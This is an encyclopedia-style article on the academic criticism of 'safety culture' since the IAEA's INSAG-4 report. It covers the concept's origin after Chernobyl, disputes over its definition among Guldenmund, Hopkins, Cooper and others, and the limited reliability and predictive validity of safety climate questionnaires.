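# Academic Criticism of the Safety Culture Concept since INSAG-4

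## INSAG-4's definition and the terms of the debate

Safety culture means the attitudes, habits and organisational arrangements that determine how seriously people in a hazardous workplace take safety. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in 1986, after the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The panel defined it in 1991 in *Safety Culture*, a short IAEA report that specialists call INSAG-4. Companies and regulators in most hazardous industries now use the term. Academic critics object that the concept is vague, that attitude questionnaires do not measure it, and that it draws attention to workers and away from how managers organise the work.

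### From Chernobyl to a definition

Chernobyl's Unit 4 exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether a turbine, as it slowed after losing its steam, could power essential equipment until the emergency diesel generators took over. Soviet experts described the accident at a meeting in Vienna that August, and INSAG wrote its account the following week in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1. According to this report, the operators ran the reactor at 200 megawatts of heat, although the rules forbade continuous operation below 700. They also withdrew most of the control rods and disabled automatic shutdown signals that would have ended the test. The reactor's design made these acts far more dangerous, because at low power more steam in the core raised the reactor's output, which produced still more steam.

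INSAG nevertheless placed the root cause in the "human element". It called for better training, audits to prevent complacency, and a permanent awareness among all staff of what a departure from procedure could do. It also said that plants had to supplement their formal procedures with a "nuclear safety culture", a new term for a process of reinforcement to be used "in conjunction with the necessary disciplinary measures". INSAG did not define the term. It was thus first presented as a remedy for rule-breaking by operators, although facts in the same report could support a wider diagnosis. Electrical rather than nuclear specialists had supplied the test procedure, and the station staff had gone ahead without formal approval from the plant's safety group.

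INSAG revised its findings in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), or INSAG-7, after new information emerged. The panel stood by its general conclusions about the causes, but it now listed the reactor's physical characteristics first among the major factors. It also called for a safety culture "at all levels and in all the organizations concerned", which extends the concept well beyond the control room.

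That widening began before 1993. In 1988 INSAG published a set of basic safety principles, INSAG-3, in which safety culture referred first of all to "the personal dedication and accountability of all individuals" whose work affects plant safety. Readers asked for something they could check at a given plant. In his foreword to INSAG-4, the IAEA's Director General conceded that the meaning had been "left open to interpretation", and INSAG itself found no consensus on it.

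### The definition, clause by clause

INSAG-4 defines safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at a nuclear plant "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

The first clause pairs characteristics with attitudes, and INSAG explained that it meant something "attitudinal as well as structural". A plant therefore falls short of the definition if its directors have cut the maintenance crew below what the work needs, even if all its staff care about safety. The clause also names organisations and individuals together, whereas the 1988 wording began with the dedication of individuals and then added "corporate self-regulation" as something to foster.

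Under INSAG's definition, an assembly of characteristics and attitudes counts as a safety culture only if safety issues get the attention they deserve, so a plant where they do not has no safety culture. In *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* (2010), a collection that reprints his influential 2000 review, Frank Guldenmund describes this usage as "a kind of safety heaven that you either have or have not". Anthropologists instead use the word "culture" for something every group has, whether good or bad.

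In the last clause, INSAG gives priority to matching attention to significance, though the clause is easy to misread as putting safety before everything else. A worn seal on an emergency cooling pump may warrant stopping the reactor, while a loose bolt on an office handrail warrants a repair slip. The wording varies elsewhere in INSAG-4. INSAG writes that an operating company's policy statement should give safety the "utmost priority, overriding if necessary the demands of production", but later expects only that concern for safety "may on occasion override production objectives". The definition does not specify who decides how significant an issue is, which is the question a production manager and a safety engineer are most likely to disagree about.

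### Components, levels and indicators

INSAG divided safety culture into two components. The first is the framework that the organisation provides, for which management is responsible. The second is how staff at all levels respond to the framework and benefit from it. Because the framework has a corporate part and a managerial part, INSAG examined three levels in total, corporate, managerial and staff. An appendix provides questions for judging each level.

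| Level | What INSAG expected | A question from the appendix, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A clear safety policy, clear lines of authority, enough staff and money, regular self-review | Does the company periodically review, at corporate level, what its safety function needs? |
| Managers | Clear duties, control of working practices, training, rewards and sanctions, audits | When safety delays a start-up, do managers use the occasion to show that safety comes first? |
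| Individuals | A questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, communication | Do staff follow procedures strictly even when a quicker method exists? |

Critics who charge that the concept blames workers can find some support in INSAG-4. The introduction opens by claiming that, acts of God aside, "any problems arising at a nuclear plant originate in some way in human error". INSAG also concluded that individuals carry heavy responsibility, and called the section on individuals especially important. But human error in that sentence can include a designer's or a director's, and in much of the report INSAG puts the burden on management. It wrote that staff attitudes depend greatly on the working environment, which managers have a duty to shape. It said that bonuses must not encourage high output at the expense of safety, and that managers should treat an error mainly as a source of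 experience, reserve discipline for repeated deficiency or gross negligence, and avoid sanctions that lead people to hide mistakes. INSAG also said that anyone judging a plant has to start at the corporate level, because safety culture "flows down from actions by the senior management". Of the 105 questions in the appendix for operating organisations, only 20 come under the heading of individuals' attitudes.

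INSAG argued that attitudes, which are hard to inspect directly, lead to tangible signs from which an assessor can infer them. The signs it proposed include limits on overtime, the number of pending work orders, the time that safety systems spend out of service, the tidiness of log-books, and cases in which a candidate's attitude to safety decided a promotion. INSAG offered its questions about safety culture as an aid to self-examination and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist. It expected every plant to reply, "But this is what we do already".

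INSAG-4's approach is weakest where it infers attitudes from visible signs. A complete log-book may come from a careful operator, or from one who fills in every line without looking at the gauges. INSAG partly acknowledged this problem when it wrote that good practices are not sufficient if people apply them mechanically. To tell the two operators apart, an assessor needs to know how visible conduct relates to what people believe, and INSAG-4 offers little explanation of this. Safety researchers borrowed an explanation from the study of organisations.

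### Organisational culture and safety climate

Organisational culture is what the members of an organisation share and pass on to newcomers. Guldenmund applied to safety a model from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who divided a culture into three layers. To help separate the layers, Guldenmund gives the example of a firm whose people think all written rules are futile and so think the same of the safety rules.

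Artefacts form the visible outer layer. In this firm's repair shop, a visitor might see safety posters, a thick manual, and permit forms with every box ticked. Artefacts are hard to interpret because ticked forms look much the same whether or not a firm respects its rules. The middle layer is espoused values, or what members say they believe. The managing director may say that procedures come first, while the fitters may say that they are mostly paperwork. What people say may not match what they do when a machine jams.

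The core consists of basic assumptions, the beliefs that members take for granted. Here members assume that written rules of any kind, whether about invoices or machine guards, do not help anyone get the work done. They seldom state such a belief, because it hardly occurs to them that anyone could think otherwise. A researcher therefore learns little by asking about it directly and has to infer it from the two outer layers. Schein held that a group learns its assumptions by solving problems and teaches newcomers the ones that have worked. Perhaps head office once wrote rules for machines that the shop no longer had, and the fitters who ignored them kept production going.

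Safety climate is a narrower idea than safety culture. It refers to the attitudes and perceptions about safety that a workforce reports at a given time, usually in a questionnaire. Research on safety climate is older than the debate about safety culture, and Guldenmund traces it to a study of a car plant in 1951. He places climate in Schein's middle layer, with the espoused values. Glendon and Stanton, in *Perspectives on safety culture* (2000), also treat climate as the more superficial concept and compare a climate survey to a snapshot of selected aspects of a culture. In the repair shop, a climate survey would show that the fitters have a low opinion of the safety procedures. Managers might conclude that the safety manual is unclear and commission a new one. The fitters would probably think no better of the new manual, because their assumption applies to all manuals.

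Guldenmund's definition of safety culture follows from this model. It covers the aspects of an organisational culture that affect attitudes and behaviour bearing on risk, whether they raise or lower that risk. The repair shop therefore has a safety culture under his definition, though a dangerous one, and none under INSAG's. Writers who switch between the two definitions can seem to agree when they do not.

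### Functionalist and interpretive views

A second disagreement concerns what managers can do about a culture. Glendon and Stanton distinguish two views. On the functionalist view, culture is something an organisation has, and managers can and should shape it to serve the organisation's aims. On the interpretive view, culture emerges from all members of a group. No part of the group owns it, and anyone who wants to change it must first understand it.

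A functionalist manager would treat the repair shop's contempt for rules as a defect. He would retrain the fitters, reward compliance and repeat the survey a year later. An interpretive researcher would spend months in the shop to find out why the rules seem futile to the fitters. She might find that the schedule leaves too little time to follow them, or that the fitters have worked out safer methods. She would also expect the firm to have more than one culture. If the fitters despise the rules and the office staff revere them, an average of their survey answers describes neither group.

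Glendon and Stanton favour the interpretive view as a way of understanding behaviour. They object that functionalist definitions imply a safety culture free of conflict and in line with the aims of whoever is in control, and they expect quick attempts to manipulate culture to fail because they rest on an inadequate model of it. They also acknowledge that the interpretive approach requires long, expensive fieldwork, and that its findings do not readily turn into a plan of action. A manager with a legal duty to prevent the next injury has some reason to be impatient with it. They observe that most organisations show elements of both approaches.

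INSAG-4 is mainly functionalist. In its account, senior management sets policy, managers institute practices, and staff respond. This approach is unsurprising in a report addressed especially to senior managers, but it gives them little insight into a workforce with settled views of its own.

Researchers who study culture usually try to describe a group without judging it, but a safety researcher cannot stay neutral about a practice that may kill someone. Guldenmund calls the marriage of safety and culture "unhappy, but nevertheless prolific". From a cultural perspective, safety measures should adapt to local ways, while a safety perspective requires the reverse. To avoid this choice, he suggests changing some of the circumstances of the work, showing repeatedly that the change is good for safety, and letting the culture adjust. In a repair shop, this could mean installing a machine guard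 that cuts the power when someone opens it. The guard works whatever the fitters think of rules, and they may come to think better of safety measures after using it for a while.

### Spread beyond the nuclear industry

The term moved into other industries before INSAG had defined it. Glendon and Stanton note that it became an issue in the official inquiry reports on the King's Cross underground station fire in London (1988) and the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster in the North Sea (1990). In April 1995 a conference in Vienna on its nuclear uses drew some 250 experts, according to *Safety culture in nuclear installations*, a summary of the meeting. The academic criticism took shape in special issues of two journals, *Work and Stress* in 1998 and *Safety Science* in 2000. In *How safety culture can make us think* (2019), Le Coze places both issues in a first wave of debate that lasted until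 the mid-2000s.

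## Conceptual reviews: is safety culture well defined?

Sue Cox and Rhona Flin titled their 1998 paper in *Work and Stress* "Safety culture: philosophers' stone or man of straw?" Alchemists hoped the philosophers' stone would turn base metal into gold. Glendon and Stanton connect it with organisations that look to a better safety culture to improve their health and safety, and they credit Cox and Flin with a warning much like their own about quick attempts to manipulate culture. A man of straw, in ordinary English, is a figure with nothing inside it, and if safety culture fits that description, companies are paying to improve something that nobody has identified.

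Cox and Flin also had more technical doubts. According to Cooper's *Towards a model of safety culture* (2000), Cox and a co-author argued in 1996 that the breadth of existing definitions made them less useful scientifically. Cooper also cites Flin's point that the field lacked a framework to unify its studies. Guldenmund cites a further doubt from the 1998 paper, about whether a questionnaire developed on oil platforms would work on building sites.

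In the same issue, Pidgeon (1998) complained in *Safety culture: key theoretical issues* that empirical studies were fragmented and had too little theory, although good theories of how organisations produce disasters already existed. He put four questions to researchers. One concerned what he called the paradox of safety culture: the shared outlook that lets people work safely can also lead them to overlook a slowly developing hazard. For example, a platform crew that has spent ten years learning to watch for gas leaks may pay no attention to corrosion in a support beam. Pidgeon also asked how a culture copes with hazards that nobody yet understands, how work groups negotiate which risks are acceptable, and how politics and power affect whether an organisation learns.

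The paradox exposes a gap in INSAG-4's definition. Safety issues can receive "the attention warranted by their significance" only if somebody knows how significant they are. Even if everyone in the platform crew had the right attitudes, the beam would still fail. Cooper reports that Pidgeon saw some protection in differing subcultures, because people who look at the work differently may notice different problems. A company that gave all its staff the same outlook would lose that protection.

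Andrew Hale edited the 2000 issue of *Safety Science* and titled his editorial "Culture's confusions". The sociologist Andrew Hopkins cites it for the judgement that writers disagree on how to use the terms and that "confusion reigns"; Hopkins (2018), in *The Use and Abuse of "Culture"*, adds that nothing had changed since. Hale also listed eight elements of "a good culture for safety", a phrase that avoids the term "safety culture". The list, as reproduced in AMSJ's *What are the elements of good safety culture?*, begins with the importance that employees, especially top managers, give to safety as a goal in "unavoidable conflict" with other goals. Hale's test was whether the organisation approves and rewards safe actions that require extra time or money. He also asked which aspects of safety people include in the concept. For example, a firm might be strict about burns and falls but give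 little thought to an explosion.

### Guldenmund's review of the definitions

Guldenmund's review appeared alongside Hale's editorial. Hale commented on drafts of the review and later supervised the thesis that reprints it, so the two assessments were not independent. Guldenmund tabulated eighteen works from 1980 to 1997 and found that sixteen stated a definition, nine of safety climate and seven of safety culture. Writers on climate generally referred to perceptions and writers on culture to attitudes, though several mixed the two.

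Some of these definitions describe different kinds of things. Zohar, whose 1980 study inspired many later surveys, defined climate as a summary of the perceptions that employees share about their work environment. Geller's "total safety culture" was a goal, a workplace where everyone feels responsible for safety and acts on it daily. Coyle and colleagues defined climate as the "objective measurement" of attitudes and perceptions, which confuses climate with the act of measuring it. Guldenmund found that most of the researchers were answering questions from a particular company or institution, and that few related their work to anyone else's.

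Definitions have also moved between organisational culture and safety culture. Cooper lists as a definition of safety culture a sentence Uttal wrote in 1983 about how shared values and beliefs combine with a company's structures and controls to create norms of behaviour. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, gives almost the same sentence as a definition of organisational culture. So do Edwards, Davey and Armstrong (2013), in *Returning to the roots of culture*, who credit it to Uttal. Organisational culture is the more plausible reading, because INSAG introduced the term "safety culture" only in 1986.

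A vague definition matters less if a model explains how safety culture works. Guldenmund looked for models that covered the cause, content and consequences of safety culture, and none satisfied him. Glennon probably came nearest, with a 1982 model of climate. In it, each employee perceives the organisation's strategy, structure, processes, people and hazards through a personal filter. These perceptions guide behaviour, which leads to products, services and accidents. Guldenmund thought this model very general. Cox and Cox sorted attitudes by their objects (equipment, rules, people and risks) but did not explain where the attitudes came from. Geller listed personal, behavioural and environmental factors without defining how they were related. Tuli and Apostolakis, who worked on risk analysis, represented safety culture as an influence on everything else, and Guldenmund objected that the culture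 itself remained "uncaused".

This gap affects investigations. Suppose the fitters in a repair shop remove a machine guard, and an investigator attributes this to a poor safety culture. If the investigator's model doesn't include the causes of culture, the inquiry stops there. With a model that did, the investigator would go on to examine the production schedule, or the head office that wrote the rules.

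Guldenmund closed his review with five findings:

1. The concepts of safety culture and safety climate are ill-defined.
2. The relationship between them is unclear.
3. Researchers have not seriously addressed the cause of either, do not agree on the content and seldom discuss the consequences.
4. No satisfying model of either exists.
5. Researchers have neglected the level of aggregation, which is the question of whether individual answers can stand for a work group or a whole organisation.

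Guldenmund's remedy was to define safety culture broadly, as whatever in an organisational culture bears on risk. This is hard to reconcile with Schein's theory, on which the definition rests. Schein's basic assumptions run through a whole organisation, so fitters who scorn all written rules do not have one culture for safety and another for paperwork. Guldenmund accepts this and writes that on Schein's account "there is no need for a specific definition for safety culture". He supplies one for the practical purpose of focusing research.

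Researchers can study safety culture without assuming it is separate from the rest of an organisation's culture, just as an economist can study a household's spending on food without assuming the household has a separate food budget. But the economist knows beforehand which purchases count as food, whereas almost any feature of an organisation's culture can affect risk, from how managers receive bad news to whom they admire. Researchers who use Guldenmund's definition therefore have to discover what affects risk in a given workplace before they can say what its safety culture includes. In the introduction to his thesis, Guldenmund declined to rule on whether the concept is valid, and concluded that safety culture is "very much what a particular researcher wants to make of it".

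### An ideal, or a property of every organisation

Much of the confusion comes from using the term in two ways. INSAG-4 uses it for an ideal that an organisation may fail to reach, while Guldenmund uses it for a property that every organisation has, whether good or bad. Reason compared the ideal to a state of grace, which people strive for but rarely attain.

Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (2021) uses the term in both senses in a booklet for pilots. It states that every organisation has a safety culture, though some are better than others, and then quotes Reason's description of an "ideal" safety culture as an engine that keeps a system resistant to its hazards regardless of current commercial concerns. The word "ideal" distinguishes the second sense from the first, but many writers omit it.

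Using "safety culture" for both a property of every organisation and INSAG's ideal can lead to faulty arguments. Suppose an airline director reasons that every organisation has a safety culture, so the airline has one; that a safety culture ensures that safety issues get the attention they deserve; and that the airline's safety issues therefore get that attention. Each premise is true in one sense of the term, but the conclusion does not follow because the director means the property of every organisation in the first premise and INSAG's ideal in the second. Few people would make this argument so explicitly, but the switch is easier to miss if one premise is in the safety policy and the other in a letter to the regulator.

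The opposite mistake is also possible. Edwards and colleagues recount that INSAG reported a lack of safety culture as a contributor to the Chernobyl accident. If the term means the ideal, this means little more than that people did not give safety the attention it deserved. A manager who takes "lack" literally may overlook the habits that the fitters in his repair shop already have for dealing with danger, and suppose that he can simply install new ones. The fitters will judge his programme by their existing habits.

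Even Guldenmund applies his definition inconsistently. Shortly after defining safety culture so that every organisation has one, he writes that a firm whose basic assumptions contain no reference to safety may not yield "sufficient evidence for the existence of a safety culture". By his own definition, such a firm has a safety culture, which may well be dangerous.

### Hopkins's case for abandoning the term

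Hopkins would banish "safety culture" from the English language. He argues that in "organisational culture", "workplace culture" and "aviation culture", the first word identifies the group that has the culture and leaves open what the culture is like, whereas in "safety culture" the first word refers to a quality. He compares it to an invented term, "punctuality culture", which could only mean a culture that emphasises punctuality. The natural meaning of "safety culture" is therefore a culture that emphasises safety, yet most people who use the term also talk about bad safety cultures. He thinks this inconsistency is possible because "safety" is a noun, and that "safe culture" would not allow it. French and Spanish speakers say "culture of safety", and he suspects that talk of bad safety cultures would never have arisen in those languages.

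This explains the ambiguity well, but it does not show that the ambiguity cannot be resolved. The first word in "political culture" names an area of life rather than a group or a quality, and people say without confusion that every country has a political culture and that some are corrupt. Writers could agree to use "safety culture" in the same way. That they failed to do so in almost three decades after INSAG-4 is a better reason to give up the term than its grammar.

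Hopkins offers replacements for both uses. Someone who means the ideal can speak of a safe culture, a culture of safety, a mindful organisation or operational excellence. Someone who assumes that every organisation has a safety culture can ask what priority the organisation gives to safety, or how it manages risk in practice, instead of asking how good its safety culture is. These questions are plainer, and an inspector could start investigating them immediately. But the question about priority is also narrower, because Pidgeon's platform crew might give safety the highest priority and still not look at the beam.

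He also objects to contrasting functionalist and interpretive views, which he thinks confuses what culture is with where it comes from. He defines culture as the collective practices of a group, or "the way we do things around here", and leaves the origin of each practice to investigation. Suppose workers on a site always wear hard hats but seldom wear the required harnesses. Managers probably engineered the first practice, while the second emerged from within the group. A researcher therefore does not need to choose between the two views before visiting the site.

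Hopkins is right about origins, but the two views also differ in other ways. Interpretive researchers hold that outsiders cannot understand a practice until they learn what it means to the people who follow it. Workers may leave off their harnesses out of bravado or because the anchor points are in the wrong places, and an observer on the ground cannot tell which. Hopkins partly allows for this when he says that "the way we do things" implies a shared judgement about the right or accepted way.

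Hopkins writes that the first definition of the term described a safety culture as an organisational culture in which "safety is an over-riding priority", and he cites Reason's book for the quotation. INSAG-4's definition does not contain that clause, and gives priority only to ensuring that safety issues receive the attention their significance warrants. The short version makes the ideal sound more extreme than it was, which strengthens Hopkins's inference that very few organisations could have a safety culture. His main point, that a safety culture is by definition a successful one and "bad safety culture" makes no sense, also holds under the full wording.

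### The replies

Few critics have joined Hopkins in proposing to drop the concept. Le Coze sorts writers on safety culture into four positions, and puts Hopkins at the critical end with the sociologist Susan Silbey, who attacks the dominant use of the concept but does not propose dropping it. Guldenmund and Edwards and colleagues study the concept with more detachment, as an object of research. Stian Antonsen would keep it provided researchers also examine power and subcultures, much as Pidgeon had urged. Reason, Cooper and the psychologist Patrick Hudson promote it as a practical tool.

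Cooper answered the charge of vagueness by specifying what a safety culture should produce. Britain's Health and Safety Commission had defined safety culture in 1993 as a "product" of values, attitudes, competencies and behaviour, but Cooper noticed that nobody had described the product. He proposed that it was visible effort, meaning how hard people work each day to improve safety and how long they persist when they meet obstacles. An observer could record how often staff confront colleagues about unsafe acts, or how quickly they fix a reported hazard. Cooper preferred such measures to accident rates, which may fall merely because a bonus scheme discourages people from reporting injuries.

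He placed this product in a model based on the psychologist Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory, in which people's thoughts, behaviour and situation influence one another. If the repair shop introduces a simpler permit form, for instance, the fitters may begin to fill it in properly. They may then form a better opinion of permits, and their supervisor may find it easier to insist on them. Researchers can measure the three elements separately and test the links between them for a person, a work group or an organisation.

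This partly supplies the causes that Guldenmund found missing. It also eases the conflict between the two uses of the term, because effort is a matter of degree and every organisation makes some. Cooper is inconsistent, however, since he also describes "creating a safety culture" as an overall goal reached through smaller ones, which again treats safety culture as an ideal. Effort also does not guarantee that people are working on the right hazard. His proposal added another definition to a field that he had already found to have too many. In a later review, *Navigating The Safety Culture Construct*, Cooper (2016) found that a "plethora of definitions" was still confusing academics and industry, and called for an urgent consensus.

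Guldenmund came to think that consensus was unnecessary. Le Coze reports that by 2010 he distinguished three approaches: an academic one based on fieldwork, an analytical one based on questionnaires, and a pragmatic one that consultants and engineers favour. They focus respectively on an organisation's past, present and future, and he considered them complementary. For example, an ethnographer might explain how a firm's fitters came to distrust rules, a survey might show how widespread the distrust is, and a consultant might plan what to do about it. But the approaches complement each other only if they concern the same thing. If the consultant is measuring the firm's distance from an ideal while the ethnographer is describing beliefs without judging them, they may be studying largely different things under the name "safety culture".

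Edwards and colleagues tried to combine the approaches in a single concept. They argue that safety researchers took their idea of culture from management writers who had already simplified it for business readers, and that each borrowing risked adding to the error. They therefore went back to three older conceptions of culture. In the normative conception, culture is something a person or group ought to have but may lack, as when we call someone "cultured". In the anthropological conception, every group has a culture, made up largely of shared beliefs and values. In the pragmatist conception, culture consists of practices that can be connected with values and reasons. The first two correspond closely to the two uses of "safety culture", and Edwards and colleagues consider INSAG-4's definition close to the normative one.

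They propose a synthesis meant to show how culture and circumstances interact to affect safety in a given workplace. Le Coze objects that they neither tested nor applied it. Any such synthesis also has to resolve the contradiction between saying that every organisation has a safety culture and saying that some have none. The simplest solution is to describe the culture first and then judge separately how safe it is, which means giving up INSAG's use of the term.

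Hudson is impatient with this sort of discussion. In a 2007 passage that Le Coze quotes, he argues that "fine distinctions of theory" are too fragile to support a system that has to work. His own tool is a maturity ladder, which grades companies in steps from bad to good and builds partly on Ron Westrum's division of organisations into pathological, bureaucratic and generative types. It immediately shows managers where they stand and what the next step is, which no ethnographer can do. Hudson is right that a tool may be useful before anyone has settled the theory behind it, as thermometers were. But a company on the third step still needs to know whether climbing to the fourth will prevent accidents, and what the ladder measures, which is a question of definition.

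Le Coze attributes the concept's survival partly to the market for it. Safety culture gives managers a sense of control, supports their claim that they care about safety, and is general enough for consultants to apply anywhere. On this account, the vagueness that troubles academics helps to sell the concept. However, commercial interests do not reliably predict positions in the debate. Cooper wrote his 2000 paper while at a consultancy, but Hopkins, who would abolish the term, has also worked as a consultant to multinational companies.

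The definitions have still not converged. Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell, writing in 2023 or later, say safety culture is under "ongoing debate" and ask why a construct disputed for so long has not fallen out of use. Regulators, meanwhile, are taking more interest in it. Sherratt and colleagues cite California's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety as an example, and report that companies must now demonstrate safety culture as a competency to obtain a licence to operate. A regulator who sets such a condition has to choose between the two uses of the term, because every applicant would pass if every organisation has a safety culture, and hardly any would if safety culture is Reason's state of grace.

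## Attitude surveys: what they measure and predict

A company that has to demonstrate its safety culture usually starts with a questionnaire. Surveys are the most popular tool in the field, partly because they quickly give managers a number to compare with last year's. Strictly speaking, surveys measure safety climate, and critics doubt that they reveal the underlying culture or predict accidents.

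### How researchers build a questionnaire

The researcher first chooses themes, usually from earlier studies, and writes statements about them, such as "My supervisor stops a job that looks unsafe". Workers mark how far they agree, often on a scale from one to five. After a trial on a small group, the questionnaire goes to the whole workforce, and a computer calculates how closely the answers to each pair of questions are correlated. If workers who say that their supervisor stops unsafe jobs also tend to say that managers answer hazard reports, factor analysis, or the closely related principal components analysis, will group the two questions into one factor. The researcher then names the factor after reading its questions, perhaps calling it "management commitment", although "trust in superiors" would fit just as well.

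Survey results depend on the researcher's judgement at every step. A questionnaire that never mentions maintenance budgets cannot produce a factor for them. The Safety Research Unit, one of the teams Guldenmund reviewed, wrote a template sentence with slots for people, activities and conditions. The template could generate 432 questions, of which the team put 65 to steel and chemical workers. Researchers also decide how many factors to keep, and they usually make the factors statistically independent, even though a worker's opinions of training and of supervisors may well be linked.

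The arithmetic also assumes that the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is as large as the step from "neither" to "agree". Guldenmund doubted this in a 2007 paper on questionnaires, but later wrote that he had found much the same factors in unpublished checks without the assumption. The choice of questions and labels probably matters more.

### The failure to replicate

If safety climate has a stable structure, different surveys should find roughly the same factors. In his 2000 review, Guldenmund showed that they did not. Dov Zohar's study of Israeli firms found eight factors. Brown and Holmes tried to confirm these in American companies and found three. Dedobbeleer and Béland tested those three on construction sites and found two. Coyle and colleagues surveyed two organisations that both cared for elderly people, and Lee surveyed a British nuclear site.

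| Study | Workforce | Questions | Respondents | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zohar (1980) | 20 Israeli industrial firms | 40 | 400 | 8 |
| Brown and Holmes (1986) | 10 American companies | 40 | 425 | 3 |
| Dedobbeleer and Béland (1991) | 9 construction sites | 9 | 272 | 2 |
| Coyle and colleagues (1995), first organisation | Care of the elderly | 30 | 340 | 7 |
| Coyle and colleagues (1995), second organisation | Care of the elderly | 32 | 540 | 3 |
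| Lee (1996) | British nuclear site | 172 | 5,295 | Up to 19 |

The result from Coyle and colleagues is the most damaging, because the two organisations did similar work and answered questionnaires of similar length. Some of the other differences are less surprising, since a questionnaire with nine questions can hardly produce eight factors and one with 172 can easily produce more.

Labels also make the findings look more scattered than they are. In 1994 Cooper and a colleague found seven factors at a packaging plant, and most of them match Zohar's closely. For example, Zohar had separate factors for the status of the safety officer and of the safety committee, which the later study combined. When Rhona Flin and colleagues sorted the factors from 18 studies into broad themes, they found management in 72% of the studies, and risk and the safety system in 67% each. Guldenmund also cites a 2001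 study of road construction by Glendon and Litherland as confirming evidence, but none of its six factors was significantly related to the percentage of safe behaviour on the job.

Cox and Flin doubted that a questionnaire written for oil platforms would work on building sites, and such a mismatch may explain part of the variation. But if each industry needs its own questionnaire, a company cannot compare its score with those of firms in other industries. *Safety Climate and Safety Outcomes* (2019), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), compared universal measures with industry-specific ones because there was still little consensus about which to use.

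### What the answers record

Across surveys, the factor that accounts for most of the variation usually concerns management or the organisation as a whole. Guldenmund argued in 2007 that such factors mostly reflect how workers feel about their managers. People base their attitudes on knowledge, experience and feelings. Most shop-floor workers seldom deal with senior managers in person and know little about their decisions, so they answer questions about senior management from their feelings.

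He supports this with an American opinion survey. Schuman and Presser asked people about a bill before Congress that hardly anyone had heard of, and got answers anyway. The answers correlated with opinions of the government's economic performance, which suggests that respondents were expressing how much they trusted the government in general. Similarly, a fitter who dislikes the managing director may give a low rating to an accident investigation procedure he has never seen.

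This is plausible, but Guldenmund inferred it from the wording of other researchers' questions, and he called his classification of their factors tentative. The inference also fits some factors badly. Zohar's largest factor, which accounted for about 41% of the variation that his eight factors captured, concerned the importance of safety training, which workers have experienced first-hand.

His second argument, which does not depend on the first, is that even a sincere and well-informed answer states what someone believes or wants to be seen to believe. This puts it among Schein's espoused values rather than his basic assumptions. Berends tried to reach the assumptions by including questions about beliefs, such as whether people can control accidents, alongside questions about norms. Analysis of answers from 434 workers at three industrial firms produced mostly factors for norms and did not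 confirm those for beliefs. Guldenmund concludes that survey results are raw material for a study of culture, and that the researcher still has to interpret them with the help of other evidence.

*Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) describes a 2010 assessment of Norway's rail administration in which questionnaires and interviews produced different results. Rolfsen argues that questionnaires alone are not enough to assess a safety culture.

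### When an average hides two groups

The level at which researchers aggregate answers can change a survey's result. Suppose a firm asks two fitters and two office workers to rate the statements "Our written procedures are useful" and "My colleagues look out for each other" from one to five.

| Respondent | Procedures are useful | Colleagues look out for each other |
|---|---|---|
| Fitter 1 | 1 | 2 |
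| Fitter 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Office worker 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Office worker 2 | 3 | 2 |

In each group, the person who rates the procedures one point higher also rates colleagues one point higher, so the correlation is +1. With all four people pooled, it is 0. Two people are too few to show a pattern, but the correlations would be the same if twenty people gave each pair of answers. Factor analysis works from correlations, so an analysis of the whole firm would treat the two questions as unrelated and miss the pattern that both groups share. The fitters trust their colleagues more than the procedures, and the office workers do the reverse, but the analysis would miss this difference too because the firm's average is 2 on both questions.

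Guldenmund notes that strongly opposed groups are not unusual in organisations. To avoid hiding these divisions in an average, researchers can first check whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. They can also match their questions to the level of the organisation they want to study. Answers about "my supervisor" describe a work group, and combining answers about twenty supervisors does not measure employees' opinion of the company.

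### Do surveys predict accidents?

A survey that measures culture inaccurately could still give useful warning of accidents if it has predictive validity. Zohar's original study looked promising. Safety inspectors ranked the factories in some industries by their safety practices, and the rankings correlated with the climate scores at 0.9 for chemical plants, 0.8 for metal plants and 0.5 for textile plants. But he had only 20 firms in four industries, or about five per ranking, and he compared the scores with inspectors' opinions rather than accident records.

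In 2007 Guldenmund, citing a 2006 paper by Sharon Clarke, put the correlation between safety climate and safety performance at 0.20 at best. A correlation of 0.20 means that two measures share 4% of their variation (0.20 squared). If scores and accident rates are roughly normally distributed, the firm with the better score will have the lower accident rate in about 56 of every 100 pairs of firms, compared with 50 by chance.

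Clarke published a meta-analysis in the same year with somewhat higher figures, which also depend on when the accidents are counted. A retrospective study counts accidents that happened before the survey, while a prospective study measures climate first and then counts the accidents that follow. Beus and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, point out that researchers have often used retrospective studies to examine a presumed effect of climate on injuries. Such a study cannot show whether the climate or the injuries came first. Workers who have just seen a colleague injured may think less of their managers. Or managers may have tightened safety after the accident, so that the survey finds a good climate in a firm with a bad record.

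*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarises the main results. Clarke found an average correlation of 0.22 in 25 retrospective studies and 0.35 in six prospective ones. Beus and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between a good organisational climate and fewer injuries in 11 studies. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found 0.39 in six studies. These correlations correspond to 5% to 15% of the variation in accidents and injuries. They are corrected for imprecise measurement, so a company using a real questionnaire should expect weaker correlations.

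Correlations with safe behaviour are higher, from 0.43 to 0.61, but the workers reported their own behaviour. Someone who wants to please the company can give favourable answers about both the safety climate and their own behaviour. Christian and colleagues also found that behaviour was slightly more strongly linked to workers' knowledge of safety and motivation to work safely than to climate.

Clarke's prospective studies did better than the retrospective ones, which is encouraging for the surveys, though six studies are not many. Individual studies that followed workplaces over time have had mixed results. Morrow and colleagues cite one by Zohar in which the climate of work groups in a single factory predicted minor injuries over the next five months. In a five-year study by Neal and Griffin, group climate predicted workers' motivation, which influenced their behaviour, which in turn predicted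 the next year's accidents, but climate did not predict those accidents directly.

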